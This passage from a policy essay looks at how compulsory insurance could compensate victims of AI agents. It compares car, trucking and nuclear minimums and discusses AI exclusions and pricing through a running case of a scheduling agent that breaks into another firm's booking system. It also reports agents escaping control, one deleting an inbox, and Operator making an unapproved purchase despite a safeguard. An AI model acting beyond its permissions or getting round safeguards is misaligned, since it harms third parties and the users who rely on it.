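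Michigan's insurers avoided most of these problems because engineers already knew that old steel tanks rust and that coated or double-walled tanks are safer. The insurers only had to base their prices on that knowledge. Yin and colleagues report that some insurers also offered discounts to owners who hired specialist firms to monitor their tanks. The Michigan results are therefore good evidence that insurers can spread known precautions, but they provide little evidence about whether insurers can invent new ones.

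### From fuel tanks to AI agents

An insurer could check some of the most useful precautions for AI agents much as it checks the age and construction of a tank. It could ask whether the scheduling agent can cancel bookings, whether a human has to approve each cancellation, and whether the contractor responds to alerts. It would find most of the answers in the agent's settings and logs. The insurer could then charge the broker less for narrower permissions, even if it didn't understand how the model worked.

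Unlike a tank, which ages slowly, an agent can change in an afternoon if the developer updates the model or the integrator gives the agent a new tool. An annual inspection would miss these changes, so the insurer would need continuing access to the logs or a requirement that the broker report them.

Insurers would find it harder to judge the model itself. An insurer that covered many businesses could compare claims involving different models and charge more to cover models that often violated access restrictions. The higher premiums would put some pressure on developers through their customers. But unlike a gas station, which can replace its tank, the broker cannot retrain the model and can only choose another one or restrict what the agent does.

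Insurers also need data on past accidents to set accurate prices. Suppose the insurer sells the broker $10 million of cover but, for lack of data, gives it credit for only half the risk that its precautions remove. The premium would then be $1 million if the broker spends nothing on precautions, $750,000 if it spends $200,000 and $600,000 if it spends $400,000. Adding the spending on precautions gives totals of $1 million, $950,000 and $1 million, so the broker would spend $200,000 instead of $400,000.

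The effect of insurance on care also depends on whether victims can trace the harm. An agent's intrusion may be harder to trace than a leak, which stays in the ground beneath the station that caused it. If only one victim in four could identify the firm responsible, full care would cut the broker's premium for $10 million of cover by $200,000. That is half of what the care costs, so the broker would spend nothing on it. Compulsory logs and a way of identifying whose agent entered a system would therefore make premiums reflect the real risk, as well as helping victims sue.

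Finally, compulsory insurance can make firms more careful only if they buy it. Regulators believed that nearly every tank owner complied with the federal rules, and Texas could check for a bond whenever a producer renewed its licence. AI agents have no licence or register that would allow a similar check, so firms like the contractor, which have the least reason to buy insurance, would be the most likely to go without it.

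## How much of a loss do compulsory minimums leave unpaid?

A firm that obeys an insurance law can still cause more harm than its policy covers. The law sets only a *compulsory minimum*, the least cover the firm must carry, and victims have to pursue the firm's own assets for any loss above the policy's limit. Existing minimums range from $10,000 for the damage a Florida driver does to other people's property to about $16 billion for an accident at an American nuclear plant.

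### Car insurance

Most American states, the EU and the UK require liability insurance for cars, but the required sums differ greatly.

| Place | Minimum for injuries | Minimum for property damage | How the sums change |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $30,000 per person, $60,000 per accident | $15,000 | Fixed increase in 2035 |
| Florida | None needed to register a car | $10,000 | New legislation |
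| North Carolina | $50,000 per person, $100,000 per accident | $50,000 | New legislation |
| EU | €1.3 million per victim or €6.45 million per accident | €1.3 million | Inflation adjustment every five years |
| UK | Unlimited | £1.2 million | New regulations |

The California DMV's *Insurance Requirements* applies to every vehicle driven or parked on the state's roads. The required insurance pays people other than the policyholder. An owner can instead deposit $75,000 with the state or buy a bond for that sum.

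California raised its auto insurance minimums in 2025. The old minimums were $15,000 for one person's injuries, $30,000 for several people's and $5,000 for property damage, according to a California Senate analysis. Insurance commissioner Ricardo Lara called the change the first update in 56 years (Lara (2023), in *Increase in Private Passenger Motor Vehicle Financial Responsibility Requirements*). Consumer prices rose more than ninefold over roughly that period, so the $15,000 minimum would have had to rise to about $140,000 to keep its value. The statute, on FindLaw, raises the per-person minimum by another $20,000 in 2035, regardless of inflation. Supporters of the change argued that 32% of accidents in 2022 would lead to injury claims above the old minimums, according to a Senate statement quoted in *Why did California increase auto insurance liability minimums?*

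Florida requires even less. An owner needs two kinds of cover to register a car, according to *Florida Insurance Requirements* from the state's motor vehicle department (FLHSMV). One pays for damage to other people's property. The other pays up to $10,000 towards the medical costs of the people it insures, whoever caused the crash, so it is not liability insurance. *What Is the Minimum Car Insurance in Florida?* confirmed in June 2026 that the state still does not require cover for injuries to others at registration. According to FLHSMV, a driver who causes an injury and is charged with a traffic offence must show that they had at least $10,000 of such cover per person at the time of the crash, so cover bought afterwards does not count.

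Lifelong care for one badly injured person can cost millions, so the European minimums come closer to covering a serious injury. The UK requires unlimited cover, which has the further advantage of never needing an update.

### Drivers with too little cover or none

Many American drivers break the law by driving uninsured, and many who obey it have too little cover. The Insurance Research Council, which insurers fund, estimated in *One in Three Drivers are Either Uninsured or Underinsured in the U.S* (2025) that the two groups made up 33.4% of drivers in 2023, ten percentage points more than in 2017.

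The Council's full study, *Uninsured and Underinsured Motorists*, estimates that 15.4% of drivers had no liability insurance. The rate ran from 5.7% in Maine to 28.2% in Mississippi, although both states require drivers to be insured. Another 18.0% were underinsured, which means they had a policy but caused injuries that cost more than its limit. That was up from 10.6% in 2017, and the rate in Colorado reached 49.7%. The underinsured rate can rise with medical costs even if nobody buys less insurance.

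Underinsurance and uninsured driving make each other worse. Americans can buy cover that pays them when the driver at fault has too little insurance. When more drivers are underinsured, the price of this cover rises, and the Insurance Research Council warns that some people may drop their insurance altogether in response.

### Trucks and a minimum from 1985

Trucking firms are a closer comparison for the broker because they are businesses, and one accident can easily cost more than a small firm owns. A company that carries ordinary freight between American states for hire must have at least $750,000 of cover for injuries and property damage. The minimum is $1 million for oil and $5 million for the most dangerous cargoes. About 456,000 property carriers must file proof of cover with the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA).

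The $750,000 minimum took effect on January 1, 1985, and has not changed since. In a report to Congress, FMCSA (2026) calculated that keeping up with general inflation would have required about $2.2 million by 2024, and keeping up with medical prices $3.7 million. Measured in medical care, the minimum has lost four-fifths of its value. FMCSA acknowledged in an earlier report that Congress expected the regulator to review and adjust the minimums from time to time, but the law does not raise them automatically. The agency began considering an increase in 2014, received almost 2,200 comments and gave up in 2017 for lack of data. It has no new rule under way. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that a House bill would raise the minimum to $5 million and link it to inflation.

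The outdated minimum looks more adequate when measured by crashes than by dollars. A 2013 government study estimated that fewer than 1% of crashes involving commercial vehicles cost more than the minimum. The same year, the Trucking Alliance, a group of freight companies that wants a higher minimum, analysed 8,692 settlements by its members. If every company had carried only the $750,000 minimum, 42% of the settlement money would have been above the coverage limit.

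The two findings are compatible. Suppose 99 crashes cost $10,000 each and one costs $2 million. Only the last exceeds the $750,000 minimum, but the $1.25 million above the minimum is also 42% of the $2.99 million total. A minimum can cover nearly every accident in full and still leave a large part of the total loss unpaid, and the few people with the worst injuries bear that part.

The Alliance's figure assumes that every trucker buys only the minimum, but most buy more. According to the American Trucking Associations, an industry body, 83% of heavy-truck policies have a limit of $1 million and only 6.5% have a lower one. FMCSA has not checked either group's data. It says it cannot properly judge whether the minimum is high enough, because many settlements are confidential and insurers do not share their claims data.

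FMCSA also regulates freight brokers like the one in the running case. An American broker must provide $75,000 of financial security, but this covers freight charges the broker fails to pay, so it would not compensate the hospital or the patients. The haulier's truck insurance would not compensate them either, because no truck crashed.

### Nuclear plants

The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 instead spreads losses too large for one company across all reactor owners. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes cover in layers. The owner of a nuclear plant must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site, at an average premium of about $1.5 million a year. If an accident costs more than that, every reactor owner in the country must contribute, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the scheme, this second layer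 can provide up to about $15 billion. If that might not be enough, a surcharge of up to 5% on each contribution can add roughly $750 million.

The owners pay into the second layer only if an accident happens, and it has never been used. Their payments are capped at $24.7 million per reactor per year, so the industry could take more than six years to contribute the full sum (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The government adjusts the contributions for inflation every five years.

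The cover pays for injury, illness, death, property damage and the living costs of evacuees. It applies to whoever is legally liable for the accident, including a supplier, so victims do not depend on the assets of the company at fault. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers advanced money to evacuated families and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, about half of the $140 million then available in the first layer.

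In return, the Act caps the industry's liability at roughly $16 billion. For damage above that, victims would depend on Congress, which has promised only to consider further relief. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident has exceeded ¥10 trillion, several times the American cap.

### Why victims seldom collect more than the policy limit

A policy limit caps what the insurer owes, and the defendant in principle owes the rest, but victims often get no more than the limit. The best evidence comes from Texas, which required insurers to report details of the claims they paid, information of a kind that FMCSA lacks.

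Zeiler, Silver and colleagues (2007), in *Physicians' Insurance Limits and Malpractice Payments*, studied 9,525 malpractice claims against doctors that ended with a payment between 1990 and 2003, excluding the smallest claims. Where they could compare the payment with the doctor's policy, 98.5% of patients received no more than the limit. About 16% received 95% to 100% of the limit, and most of these received exactly the limit. Doctors paid something themselves, apart from any deductible, in only 62 of the 9,525 cases (0.65%).

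Payments at the limit were much more common when the policy was small, making up 35% of claims against doctors with $250,000 of cover or less and 3.5% where the cover was above $1 million. The limits probably influenced the payments, since so many patients' losses are unlikely to have matched the doctor's policy limit exactly by chance.

Jury verdicts are better evidence than these settlements, which do not show what each patient had lost. *Policy Limits, Payouts, and Blood Money* (Silver, Hyman and colleagues, 2015) reports that patients collected 87% of what juries awarded when the award was below the policy limit. When an award exceeded the limit, they collected only 15% of the excess.

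Both sides have reasons to settle at the policy limit. Suppose a patient has lost $3 million and the doctor has a $500,000 policy. The patient's lawyer, who usually earns a share of whatever the patient collects, can take $500,000 now or spend years winning a larger award and then try to seize the doctor's property. Texas law protects a family's home from most creditors. Lawyers told the researchers that they often reject cases if the doctor's policy is too small. The insurer, meanwhile, may have to pay the whole verdict if it unreasonably rejects a settlement offer within the limit, under a Texas rule from *Stowers v. American Indemnity* (1929).

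Doctors who faced claims over newborn babies had less insurance than other doctors, even though these claims tend to be the largest, and 32% of them ended at the policy limit. Texas does not require doctors to have insurance. The typical policy stayed at $500,000 for years while inflation reduced its value, as it did with the trucking minimum. Silver and colleagues recommend that states require a minimum and index it to inflation.

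It is uncertain how far these results apply to firms that run AI agents. The data cover one state and one profession, and a company has no family home to protect. But a small company's lenders often have first claim on its assets, and bankruptcy is expensive for everyone. Silver and colleagues also report that patients lost a similar proportion of their awards when the defendant was a hospital or a nursing home. So victims may not collect everything a small firm owns on top of its insurance.

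### Guarantee funds, direct claims and pools

A *guarantee fund* pays victims when the person responsible is uninsured or unidentified. In the UK, the fund is the Motor Insurers' Bureau (MIB), which insurers finance, so insured drivers ultimately pay for uninsured ones. EU law requires every member state to have a similar body. Some people drive uninsured without knowing that it is illegal. MIB's *New research shows young drivers most likely to be accidentally uninsured* reports that a quarter of drivers aged 18 to 24 did not know that any vehicle on a public road must have insurance.

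A fund for AI agents could help victims who cannot discover whose agent harmed them, much as the MIB helps victims of hit-and-run drivers. But motor funds often restrict claims for property damage by unidentified vehicles, because such claims are easy to fake, and the hospital's claim for its medicines might be restricted in the same way. A fund that only replaces a missing policy also wouldn't pay the part of a loss that exceeds an existing policy's limit.

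Some American states deal with that problem through the victim's own insurance. North Carolina now requires all new and renewed policies to include cover against underinsured drivers, according to NC State Extension's *NC Auto Insurance Minimum Coverage Levels to Increase Starting 7/1*. The injured driver receives more money, but has paid for it through premiums. Making hospitals insure themselves against harm caused by other companies' AI agents would be harder to justify.

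A *direct claim* lets the victim claim from the insurer without first suing the insured person. EU law gives victims of car accidents this right, and Britain has kept it. In most American states, a victim normally has to win against the insured person first. British law also lets victims of other accidents claim from the insurer of an insolvent business. If the broker closed after the accident, its customers and lenders could not take the insurance money ahead of the hospital. A direct claim is still subject to the policy limit.

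Only an industry pool like the second nuclear layer adds money above the limit. It works for American reactors because the government knows where all of them are and the owners cannot leave the scheme unnoticed. A pool also makes careful companies pay for a careless one's accident, which gives them a reason to watch one another but can seem unfair.

### A $2 million minimum in the running case

Suppose the law required the broker and the contractor to carry $2 million of liability insurance each. Under several liability, with the same shares of fault as before, the developer pays $3 million and the integrator $2 million in every row of the table. The broker owes $4 million and the contractor $1 million.

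| What the victims can reach | Broker's share | Contractor's share | Victims collect | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance, all assets | $1 million | $0.5 million | $6.5 million | $3.5 million |
| Both policies and all assets | $3 million | $1 million | $9 million | $1 million |
| Both policies but no assets | $2 million | $1 million | $8 million | $2 million |
| Broker's policy excludes the claim | $1 million | $1 million | $7 million | $3 million |
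| Contractor's policy excludes the claim | $3 million | $0.5 million | $8.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Both policies exclude the claim | $1 million | $0.5 million | $6.5 million | $3.5 million |

The last three rows assume that victims can reach all of the two firms' assets.

If victims can collect the firms' own assets as well as the insurance, the minimum raises their recovery from $6.5 million to $9 million. If the policy limit is a hard cap, they collect $8 million. Judging by the Texas verdicts, the actual amount would probably fall in between. If victims collected 15% of the $2 million that the broker owes above its limit, they would get another $300,000, for a total of $8.3 million.

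The two firms have bought $4 million of cover between them, but the victims can use only $3 million of it. The contractor owes $1 million, which uses half of its policy, and under several liability the other half cannot pay the broker's debt. A single $4 million policy covering whichever firm is liable, together with the broker's $1 million in assets, would pay the full $5 million that the two firms owe. Nuclear insurance avoids the same waste by covering everyone who may be liable for an accident.

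Inflation would gradually reduce the minimum's real value. If Congress left it at $2 million for 39 years, and prices rose as they did between 1985 and 2024, it would be worth about $684,000 in today's money. If losses and the firms' assets kept pace with prices, the victims would collect the equivalent of about $7.7 million instead of $9 million.

### What exclusions do to the result

Policies also list losses that the insurer will not pay for. If the broker's and the contractor's policies both excluded harm from unauthorised access to computer systems, the amount victims could collect would fall back to $6.5 million, even though both firms had obeyed the law and paid their premiums. If victims also could not reach the two firms' own assets, they would collect only the $5 million from the developer and the integrator. An exclusion in the broker's policy alone would cost the victims $2 million,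 and one in the contractor's alone would cost them $500,000.

Some exclusions change who goes unpaid without changing the total unpaid. Suppose, as before, that the medicines make up $4 million of the loss and the injuries $6 million. If the policies cover only bodily injury, the broker's insurer pays the patients $2 million. The broker still owes the patients $400,000 and the hospital $1.6 million, and has $1 million to pay them. The victims still collect $9 million in total. But if creditors share the broker's money in proportion to their claims, the hospital is left with $800,000 unpaid, compared with $400,000 under a policy that covers both kinds of harm.

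Other terms reduce the limit itself. Some policies count the cost of defending a lawsuit towards it, so if the broker spent $500,000 on lawyers, $500,000 less would be available to the victims. Many policies also have an annual limit on total claims, which matters for software because the same fault can recur. If the agent caused three losses like this one in a year, the broker would owe $12 million, and a policy with an annual limit of $2 million would pay a sixth of it.

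Exclusions do less harm if the law provides other cover for the same loss. The NRC explains that all American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents because the Price–Anderson Act covers them. A household near a reactor therefore loses nothing from the exclusion in its home insurance, as long as the fund under the Act is large enough.

Trucking law makes the insurer pay the victim first and recover the money from its customer later, as some car insurance laws do. A carrier that relies on insurance to meet the federal minimum must have a clause called the MCS-90 endorsement in its policy. If a court finds the carrier liable for a crash caused by negligent use of its trucks, the insurer must pay the victim up to the federal minimum even if the policy excludes the claim. A similar clause in the broker's and contractor's policies would protect the victims' $9 million against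 exclusions, as long as the insurer could not take the broker's $1 million before the victims collected it.

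## Can harm by AI agents be insured, and who should have to buy cover?

A legislature can require insurance policies to include a clause like the MCS-90 endorsement, but it cannot make insurers sell the policies. In late 2026, insurers are still deciding how much harm by AI to cover. Some are excluding it from their ordinary policies, while a few specialist firms sell policies written for AI agents.

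### Exclusions in general liability policies

A commercial general liability policy normally pays when an American business injures an outsider or damages their property. Many insurers build these policies from standard forms written by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which belongs to the data company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The table shows Verisk's description of each exclusion, from Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), and its likely effect in the running case.

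| Form | What the insurer no longer pays for | Likely effect in the running case |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | The broker's policy pays neither the patients nor the hospital |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only, such as defamation | None |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in policies for a firm's products and completed work | The integrator's product policy pays neither the patients nor the hospital |

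CG 35 08, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), is broadly worded. It removes cover for harm "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a learning system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". Because the definition depends on what the system can do, a model that can write text or code fits it even if the harm came from a cancelled booking and not from anything the model wrote.

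American courts tend to read "arising out of" broadly but to resolve unclear exclusions in the customer's favour. The contractor could argue that the loss arose from its own inattention and not from AI. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that no leading case yet shows how courts will interpret these exclusions.

The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover company directors, professional mistakes and managing benefit plans. *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (Crawford, 2026) quotes the exclusion as applying to any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Read literally, that would include a spam filter. *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* (The Decoder) reports that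 AIG and Great American have also asked American regulators to let them exclude AI risks. AIG told regulators in Illinois that it expected claims over generative AI to increase.

Nobody knows how many policies now contain such exclusions. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, said in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. He defends exclusions because an insurer without them might refuse the customer altogether. That is a fair point from the broker's side, since a policy that excludes AI still pays if a visitor slips in the customer's office, but it leaves the hospital without cover for harm caused by AI. McMullin expects most kinds of business insurance to acquire some AI exclusion quickly, but she thinks some insurers will cover the risk for an extra charge, because customers who use AI everywhere will not want a policy that leaves it out.

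### Silent cover in older policies

A policy gives *silent cover* if it neither includes nor excludes AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) finds that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from silent cover, and *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the report's figure as more than 90%. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for agents and so gains if businesses distrust their old policies. But the report's other contributors include staff of large insurers whose own policies give silent cover.

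Whether a policy that doesn't mention AI pays for a loss can depend on how a lawyer describes the accident. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that AI may be the cause of the loss, the tool somebody used, the product that failed or part of the background, and that each description leads to a different policy.

In the running case, the broker's general liability policy is the one most likely to pay for spoiled medicines and injured patients, if it has no AI exclusion. A cyber policy is less likely to pay, even though the case involves an intrusion, because cyber policies commonly exclude bodily injury and damage to physical goods, which general liability policies traditionally cover. Once an insurer adds the CG 40 47 exclusion to the general liability policy, the broker may have no cover for the patients' injuries under either policy. The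 haulier may do better by claiming on its own insurance. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) suggests that cyber or property policies may pay for business that a company loses when a logistics platform fails.

After the NotPetya malware spread around the world in 2017, insurers found they might have to pay for a cyberattack under policies never meant to cover one. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, responded by requiring its insurers to say expressly whether their property policies covered cyber losses. Trout and colleagues want regulators to set a deadline for insurers to do the same for AI. This would end many disputes over coverage, but insurers may choose to exclude AI losses, and victims would then lose even the chance of winning a dispute.

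### Policies written for agents

Leung and colleagues compared 26 insurance products and exclusions with 55 kinds of AI failure, from invented answers to rogue agents. AIUC's policy is the broadest on paper, since its public materials describe cover for 44 of the 55 failures. AIUC offers up to $50 million in cover. Armilla, which writes policies on behalf of other insurers, raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026.

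Leung and colleagues found 461 combinations of product and failure on which insurers had taken a public position. Insurers claimed to cover 53% of these, excluded 20% and left the rest unclear. The researchers treat the 53% as an upper limit because they worked from public materials, including advertising, rather than signed contracts. An insurer's promise on a product page to cover "AI errors" shows little about what it would pay after an intrusion into a stranger's booking system.

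AIUC links its cover to an audit against its own safety standard, AIUC-1. According to Fortune (2025), the standard combines existing frameworks, including one from the US standards agency NIST, with added safeguards that an auditor can check. Like a tank insurer's interest in double walls, this link could spread precautions already known to work.

Some AI insurance policies do not protect outsiders. Munich Re's aiSure, on sale since 2018, backs a business's promise to its customers about how well its AI will perform. The hospital was not a customer of the broker or the integrator and received no such promise.

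The broker in the running case could probably find $10 million of cover, because insurers sell policies with limits that high. But it has only $1 million to protect, so it has little reason to buy that much cover unless the law requires it.

Criddle and Harris (2025) reported in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* that two large developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits because insurers would not cover the full damages they might owe.

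### The claims that insurers expect

In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that insurers were preparing for claims worth millions of dollars over agents that had escaped their makers' control. According to Sina's *英媒称保险公司正准备应对因AI代理“失控”而引发的数百万美元索赔* (2026), which summarises the report, the Hugging Face intrusion was among the incidents that led insurers and their lawyers to examine whether insurers would have to pay. Insurers were also worried that lawsuits against executives such as OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei could lead to claims under directors' and officers' insurance.

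That insurance mainly protects executives, and companies that have to reimburse them, against claims over how they ran the business. It usually excludes bodily injury and property damage. Shareholders who sued because an incident reduced the value of their shares might collect from it, but the hospital and the patients probably could not.

Swift (2026) reports in *Large losses likely before AI becomes stand-alone insurance class* that existing policies, which were not designed for AI, will probably absorb a few large losses before insurers treat AI as a separate class of business. If so, victims of early accidents could be more likely to be compensated than later victims, whose claims would arise after insurers had added exclusions.

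### Why agents are hard to price

Insurers usually base premiums on past claims, and there are few for AI agents. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) describes a Gallagher survey which found that one in five insurance professionals had customers with losses linked to AI. To set a premium, an insurer also needs to know how many agents were running and what each failure cost. The best-known incidents are not much help, because the escapes disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had caused no reported damage, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026).

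It can also be hard to learn from an accident. An OpenClaw agent deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI laboratory, and the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* reports that it was not easy to reconstruct exactly what the agent had done and why. The records were thin, and the same agent may behave differently when given the same task again.

Claims data also goes out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, an agent that can work unaided for one hour when a one-year policy begins can work for eight hours when it ends. An insurer that waited two years for claims data would be pricing cover for current agents using data from agents that could handle tasks only one sixty-fourth as long.

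Their alternative is to test the agent and use its scores in place of a claims record, much as cyber insurers learn from hired hackers who probe a customer's defences. Tests should work well for common mistakes, but rare ones are harder to catch. If a scheduling agent breaks into another company's system once in every 10,000 bookings, a test of 1,000 bookings would miss this about nine times in ten, yet a broker that makes 50,000 bookings a year should expect five intrusions. Few of them would cost close to $10 million, but the insurer would not have priced any of them.

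The law adds to the uncertainty. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that it is unsettled whether AI companies are legally responsible for securing their models or share that responsibility with users. An insurer cannot price the broker's liability accurately without knowing how much of a loss a court would assign to the broker.

### One fault, many claims

The most serious obstacle is that many insured firms use the same few models. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models used in more than 80% of deployments.

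Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 brokers for $2 million each, and each broker has a 2% chance a year of an accident that uses up its whole policy. The insurer expects 20 claims a year, costing $40 million. If the accidents are independent, $70 million, enough for 35 claims, would cover a year's claims in more than 999 years out of 1,000.

If all the brokers instead use one model, and every accident comes from a single fault with a 2% chance of appearing in any year, the average cost is still $40 million a year. But in one year out of 50, all 1,000 brokers claim at once and the insurer owes $2 billion. With $70 million, it could pay 3.5% of that. Even if the shared fault accounts for only a tenth of each broker's risk, a $2 billion year still happens about once in 500 years.

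Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers could absorb a very large loss by one customer more easily than "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Leung and colleagues, who quote him, found no publicly offered product that covers this kind of loss across many insured firms. According to The Royal Gazette, the broker Gallagher Re advises reinsurers, which insure insurers, to treat AI as a danger to the whole market and to limit the total they could owe.

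Trout and colleagues go further and recommend that insurers exclude losses they cannot yet insure, such as those caused by the model supplier's failures. This makes sense for an insurer but could be costly for the hospital. If the agent entered the haulier's system because the model tends to work around restrictions, the broker's insurer could blame the supplier and refuse to pay. The broker's policy would exclude the kind of accident that makes agents different from ordinary software, though it would still pay for the warehouse roof that came down after an ordinary booking mistake.

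For the largest losses, Trout and colleagues suggest an insurer jointly owned by developers, bonds whose investors lose money if a catastrophe happens, and government support. They warn that insurers might otherwise withdraw all at once, as they did from terrorism cover after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The jointly owned insurer would resemble the second layer of nuclear insurance, with developers in place of reactor owners.

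### Insurance needs liability behind it

A liability insurer pays only what its customer owes. Weil, whose case for strict liability appears above, and his colleague Mackenzie Arnold used this point to answer a California policy report, which had suggested that encouraging insurance would lead AI companies to bear the costs they impose on others. In their comments, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), they argue that a company that does not expect to be liable has no reason to buy the insurance and too little reason to reduce the risk.

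They add that making insurance compulsory would not solve the problem. If gaps in the law, immunity or weak enforcement let companies escape liability, premiums will no longer reflect the risk. Suppose the broker were liable for only one in ten of the accidents its agent caused. Full care would then cost it $400,000 but save only $80,000 in premiums on $10 million of cover, so it would buy the required insurance, take no care and leave most victims unpaid.

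The argument is sound for ordinary liability insurance. It does not rule out a law that requires the insurer to pay the victim, whoever was at fault, because such a law would create the liability that Weil and Arnold consider missing.

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares three policies. The stick is tort liability. The carrot is immunity from liability for companies that accept measures such as outside audits and public disclosure. The net is a no-fault scheme that compensates victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. Insurers could run or finance this scheme, but it is not liability insurance.

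Haykel gives an example of why the net may be needed. In 2025 OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without his permission, although OpenAI had built in a safeguard against unapproved purchases. Haykel concludes that agents may cause harm even when nobody has been grossly negligent. A trial over $31 would also make no sense. He favours combining the three policies but leaves open how to do it.

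Immunity looks the least attractive for outsiders. If the developer in the running case had earned it by passing an audit, the victims could collect at most $6.5 million from the other three firms. Weil and Arnold also object that immunity would remove much of the reason to take precautions the auditors had not asked for. Under negligence law, a company can already use a good audit as evidence that it was careful. A no-fault scheme would pay the hospital and the patients more reliably, but its effect on how careful companies are would depend on who paid for it. Charging every deployer the same fee would repeat the mistake of Michigan's fuel-tank fund.

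### Who should have to buy the policy?

One design copies car insurance and makes each deployer buy its own cover. The insurer can see what job the agent does and which systems it can change, and can set the premium accordingly. But the state would have to check that a very large number of small firms had cover, and their insurers would have good reason to exclude faults in the model from the policy. The hospital would still have to prove that the broker was liable.

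Under a second design, the developer must buy the cover. There are few developers to check, and an insurer with one large customer can afford to study its training and testing. But the policy may be too small for the losses. If one fault led to 1,000 losses of $10 million each, a $50 million policy would pay $50,000 towards each, and a $1 billion policy would pay $1 million, a tenth of each loss. The developer in the running case can pay any sum without insurance, so compulsion would matter more for smaller developers. Requiring developers to buy cover would also do little to make deployers careful unless developers charged more for dangerous uses.

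The UK chose a third design for self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if a car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the people injured, who do not have to prove that anybody was careless or that the car was defective. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was legally responsible, such as the manufacturer. The insurer must still pay an injured pedestrian if the owner altered the software without authority, or failed to install an update they should have known was critical to safety, but it may be able to recover the payment from the owner.

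Suppose the same rule applied to agents, and the broker had $10 million of cover. Its insurer would pay the hospital and the patients in full, then seek repayment from the others. If fault were divided as before and each company owed only its own share, the insurer would recover $3 million from the developer, $2 million from the integrator and the contractor's last $0.5 million. It would bear the remaining $4.5 million, and the broker's premium would reflect that.

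The main advantage is that the insurer takes over the hardest work, which is claiming against the developer and the integrator. It has experts, brings many such cases and can wait years for a result, whereas the patients need money for treatment. Its claims also keep some pressure on the developer and the integrator, but only to the extent that the law makes them liable. If nobody was careless and nothing was defective, the insurer recovers nothing and the broker's premium has to cover the whole loss. The EU's product liability directive also would not let the insurer recover what it had paid for the hospital's medicines, since a business could not have claimed for them.

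Copying the British Act exactly would leave a gap too. The Act covers injury without limit but property damage only up to £1.2 million per accident, so most of the $4 million loss of medicines would not be covered. It has also barely been tested in practice, because Britain has been slow to approve self-driving cars for general use.

The European Parliament's 2020 proposal would have placed the main duty to insure on deployers, which it classed as frontend operators. The frontend operator of a high-risk AI system would have needed liability insurance for up to €2 million for death and injury, and up to €1 million for property damage or for serious non-physical harm that led to a provable economic loss. If the combined claims from one accident exceeded these limits, each victim's compensation would have been reduced proportionally. Backend operators would have needed adequate business or product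 liability insurance.

If euros are treated as dollars, the patients would have shared $2 million of their $6 million and the hospital would have received $1 million of its $4 million. The remaining $7 million would have gone unpaid under this rule, however rich the operator, because the caps applied to liability as well as insurance. A scheduling agent would probably not have been on the high-risk list, in which case the broker would not have needed insurance.

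The Commission did not take up the idea. Its AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, contained no insurance requirement and only provided for a later review of whether one was needed. The new product liability directive does not require insurance either.

These designs can work together. A deployer's insurer could pay victims first, including for faults in the model, and a jointly owned insurer that the developers financed could reimburse it whenever one fault affected many firms. The deployer's insurer would then have less reason to insist on the exclusion that would hurt the hospital most. Someone would still have to decide which losses came from the model, but insurers would argue about that after the victims had been paid.

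### How would anyone know that an agent is insured?

An AI agent has no equivalent of a car's number plate, which British police can read with a camera and check against a national insurance database.

Developers that host their own models seem best placed to check that customers have cover. A developer could refuse to run an agent until the customer supplied a valid policy number, and the insurer could report when the policy lapsed. Trout and colleagues already want insurers to work with model suppliers to track how much AI their customers use and whether safeguards are in place. A developer competing for customers might not check closely, so the law would need to give it a reason to, for example by making it pay for harm by agents it had allowed to run uninsured. The contractor would then find it hard to avoid buying cover.

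Websites could also check whether an agent is insured. The agent could present a signed digital certificate naming its insurer, the policy limit and the actions covered, and a booking system could turn away agents without one. This would help the haulier with agents that identify themselves and ask for access, but it would not have stopped the agent in the running case, which went in without permission. The certificate would also have to be updated when the agent's abilities change, because an insurer that set its premium for a tool that reads bookings may not pay for harm caused by one that can cancel them.

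Neither check works well for open-weight models that the developer does not host. For a few dangerous jobs, such as controlling a power grid, the state could require a licence and ask for proof of insurance at each renewal, as Texas does with oil producers. That would be excessive for an agent that books gym classes. Andrew, who ran one from home, would probably never have thought of insuring it. For people like him, requiring sellers to include cover in the agent's price would be more practical, although that would not reach someone who built an agent from free software.
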